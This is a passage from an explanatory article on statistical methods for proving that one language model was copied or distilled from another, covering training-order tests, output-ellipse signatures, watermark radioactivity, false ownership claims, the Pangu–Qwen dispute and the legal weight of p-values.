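Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 public models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training order is on record. Some were averages of several fine-tuned models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. For the three Pythia models with the weakest results, loss on the original training text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so their makers had escaped detection only by making them much worse at predicting such text.

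The test also exposed an apparent mistake in a model's documentation. EleutherAI says it trained one version of Pythia on data without duplicates, but that version's probabilities followed the order of the dataset with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Most APIs don't report the probability of text the customer supplies. The owner can estimate it from sampled answers instead, and Kuditipudi and colleagues still obtained low p-values this way. Identifying a model from text posted online is harder. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens, while a second needed only a few hundred but requires the owner to repeat the end of the training run several times with the data in a different order. In tests on very small models, the second method stopped working once the copier had fine-tuned the model on about 1 per cent as much data as the original training used.

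### A signature in every output

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size in 2024, later found a more distinctive property of language models' outputs (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025). Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts the possible vectors on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipse in many dimensions.

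In two dimensions, suppose the rescaled vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, and the last layer triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Every output (a, b) then satisfies

(a/3)² + b² = 1.

The output (1.8, 0.8) fits, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The output (1.8, 0.7) gives 0.85, so it came from another model. In tests with four open models, each output fit the model that produced it several orders of magnitude more closely than it fit the others. The method even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

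The signature is hard to fake because calculating the ellipse takes many outputs and a lot of computation. Five points determine an ellipse in two dimensions, but a model with a hidden size of d requires d(d + 3)/2 outputs, which is about 8.4 million when d is 4,096. At 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs would have cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Calculating the ellipse from those outputs would take longer still, perhaps thousands of years for a model with 70 billion weights, according to a rough extrapolation. Finlayson and colleagues have not proved that no shortcut exists.

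The test can help show that a particular provider's model produced a disputed answer, but it needs the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which most APIs no longer return. It is also easy to evade. Any change to the last layer changes the ellipse, so the test can't recognise a stolen model if the thief has fine-tuned that layer.

### Watermarked text in a student's training data

To detect distillation, a provider can watermark the text that its model writes. In one common method, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a "green list" of, say, a quarter of the vocabulary. The provider adds a small amount to the logits of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often. Someone with the key can then count the green tokens in a text. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 250 should be green, with a standard deviation of 13.7, so 350 would be clear evidence of the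 watermark.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the "green" tokens the watermark favours. If 26 per cent of the student's tokens are green instead of the expected 25, the difference is less than one standard deviation in a sample of 1,000 tokens, but 23 standard deviations in a sample of a million. The tester must count each combination of previous tokens and next token only once, because repeated phrases aren't independent evidence.

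Different pairs of tokens have unrelated green lists, so the student's preference for green tokens shows up only after pairs that were in its training data. A tester who can run the student directly can feed it watermarked text and record its prediction at every position. This is far more sensitive than scoring text the student writes itself, which is all an API allows.

Sander and colleagues used a watermarked Llama 2 chat model as the teacher and fine-tuned an older Llama model, the student, on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers. With direct access to the student, they detected the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5 per cent of the training text came from the teacher. The student scored about the same on benchmarks as it did without the watermark, so the copier would have had no obvious sign of it.

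The evidence is stronger if the provider has kept the answers it sold to the copier. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when a tenth of the text in the provider's records had been used to train the student model, and around 10⁻⁶ when only 0.1 per cent had. A copier who spreads requests over thousands of accounts, as in the campaigns alleged in 2026, therefore weakens the evidence, but it may still be enough.

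A watermark can be evidence of copying only if the provider added it to its answers before the copier collected them. The copier can also remove the watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models can learn to write watermarked text but lose the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. Rewriting the answers with another model before training should also remove most of the watermark, because it replaces the original model's word choices.

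*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how owners of written material can mark their text by adding passages about an invented person or thing. If a model can reproduce the invented details, it has probably trained on those passages. The passages read like ordinary prose, so a filter for strange strings is less likely to remove them.

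| Evidence | Access to the suspect | What the owner needs | Reported result | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit string in weights | Weights | A mark added in training | All 256 bits correct after fine-tuning | A second mark, distillation |
| Secret inputs | Answers | A mark added in training | 100 of 100 matches, against 7 for an unmarked model | Heavy fine-tuning, distillation |
| Neuron matching | Weights | Its own weights | All 69 related pairs found | Shuffling (basic version only), distillation |
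| Training order | Probabilities, or many answers | Shuffled data and a record of the order | p about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of over 40 models | Changes that badly damage the model |
| Output ellipse | One complete set of log-probabilities | Its own last layer | Correct model identified in every comparison | Any change to the last layer |
| Watermarked training text | Weights, or many answers | Watermarked outputs | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5 per cent marked text and direct access | Further training on normal text |

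### False claims of ownership

A dishonest developer could use the same methods to accuse an innocent rival. With the bit-string method, anyone who has the rival's weights can make up a secret table after the model is trained. They draw random rows, compute each sum and reverse the signs in every row that gives a negative result. Every row then gives a 1 when applied to the rival's weights. With a trigger set, the accuser can put 100 images through the rival's model, write down its answers and call them the secret labels.

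The newer tests have similar weaknesses. An accuser could sort its training examples by the probabilities that the rival's model gives them, then falsely claim to have trained in that order. To fake a match on the basic neuron test, it could rearrange its own model's neurons to line up with the rival's.

An accuser can't tailor its evidence to a rival's model if it has to fix that evidence before the model exists. Adi and colleagues propose that the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the watermark's images and labels with a reliable date, for instance on a blockchain, and reveal the contents only in a dispute. A dated hash of the weights or the training order would also work. Dates also help when a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model and claims to own it.

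Even a dated commitment may not be enough if the accuser chose the inputs dishonestly. Adversarial examples often fool several independently trained models in the same way, so an accuser who submits them as secret inputs can incriminate a model they have never seen. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) describes this attack. It succeeded against every scheme that fitted the paper's general description, and against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service.

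The calculation for 40 matches out of 100 assumed that an innocent model would match 10 per cent of the time. If most classifiers mistake the accuser's images for an ostrich, an innocent model might match 80 per cent of the time, and the tiny p-value would be meaningless. A judge could check this by running the same inputs through several models known to be independent. Better still, a trusted registry could choose the images and labels at random before the owner starts training, so that a dishonest owner could not manipulate them.

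*FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same problem with fingerprints that compare two models' answers to chosen inputs. After an attack on three such methods, models that were not copies appeared about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more similar. The paper proposes comparing the suspect model's answers with a target fixed in advance instead of with another model's answers.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

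In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Both companies had published their models' weights. The group calculated how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' results.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics of the analysis replied that the same calculation gave high correlations for other pairs of models. An unsigned letter, supposedly from a member of the Pangu team, supported the accusation, but outsiders couldn't verify who wrote it.

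A correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the profiles of unrelated models correlate. The profiles (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 5, 6) have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. If the spread of the weights tends to change with depth in most language models, unrelated models will have similar profiles. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so dozens of layers don't provide dozens of independent pieces of evidence.

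This doesn't show that Huawei was telling the truth. A better test would match individual neurons between the two models and report how often it wrongly flags models that were trained independently. Zhu and colleagues had published such a test months earlier. Its stronger version can compare models with different architectures, but they had not tried it on this pair.

### From a p-value to a legal case

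A p-value of one in a million means that independent models would produce evidence at least this strong about once in a million times. This differs from the chance that the rival is innocent, which also depends on how many models the owner tested and what else is known. The distinction matters less when the p-value is very small, but even then the p-value accounts only for chance, not for a mislabelled file, a flaw in the software or a dishonest accuser.

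Even if a court accepts that one model derives from another, the rival may have had permission. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 14B under a licence that lets others modify and reuse it if they keep the required notices. If Huawei had used the model, the legal question would mainly have been whether it gave proper credit. Meta allows companies to build products on Llama 3 but, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note, requires them to say so. In other cases, a court may need to decide whether copyright or trade secret law protects the weights, or whether training on a model's answers broke a contract. Statistical evidence can't settle those questions, but it may persuade a judge to order the rival to disclose its training records, which could be much better evidence.

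None of these methods prevents copying. They may deter a company that plans to sell or publish the copy, because the owner could then test it. If a criminal group or intelligence agency runs stolen weights on its own computers, the owner has nothing to test unless the model or enough of the text it generates later becomes public.
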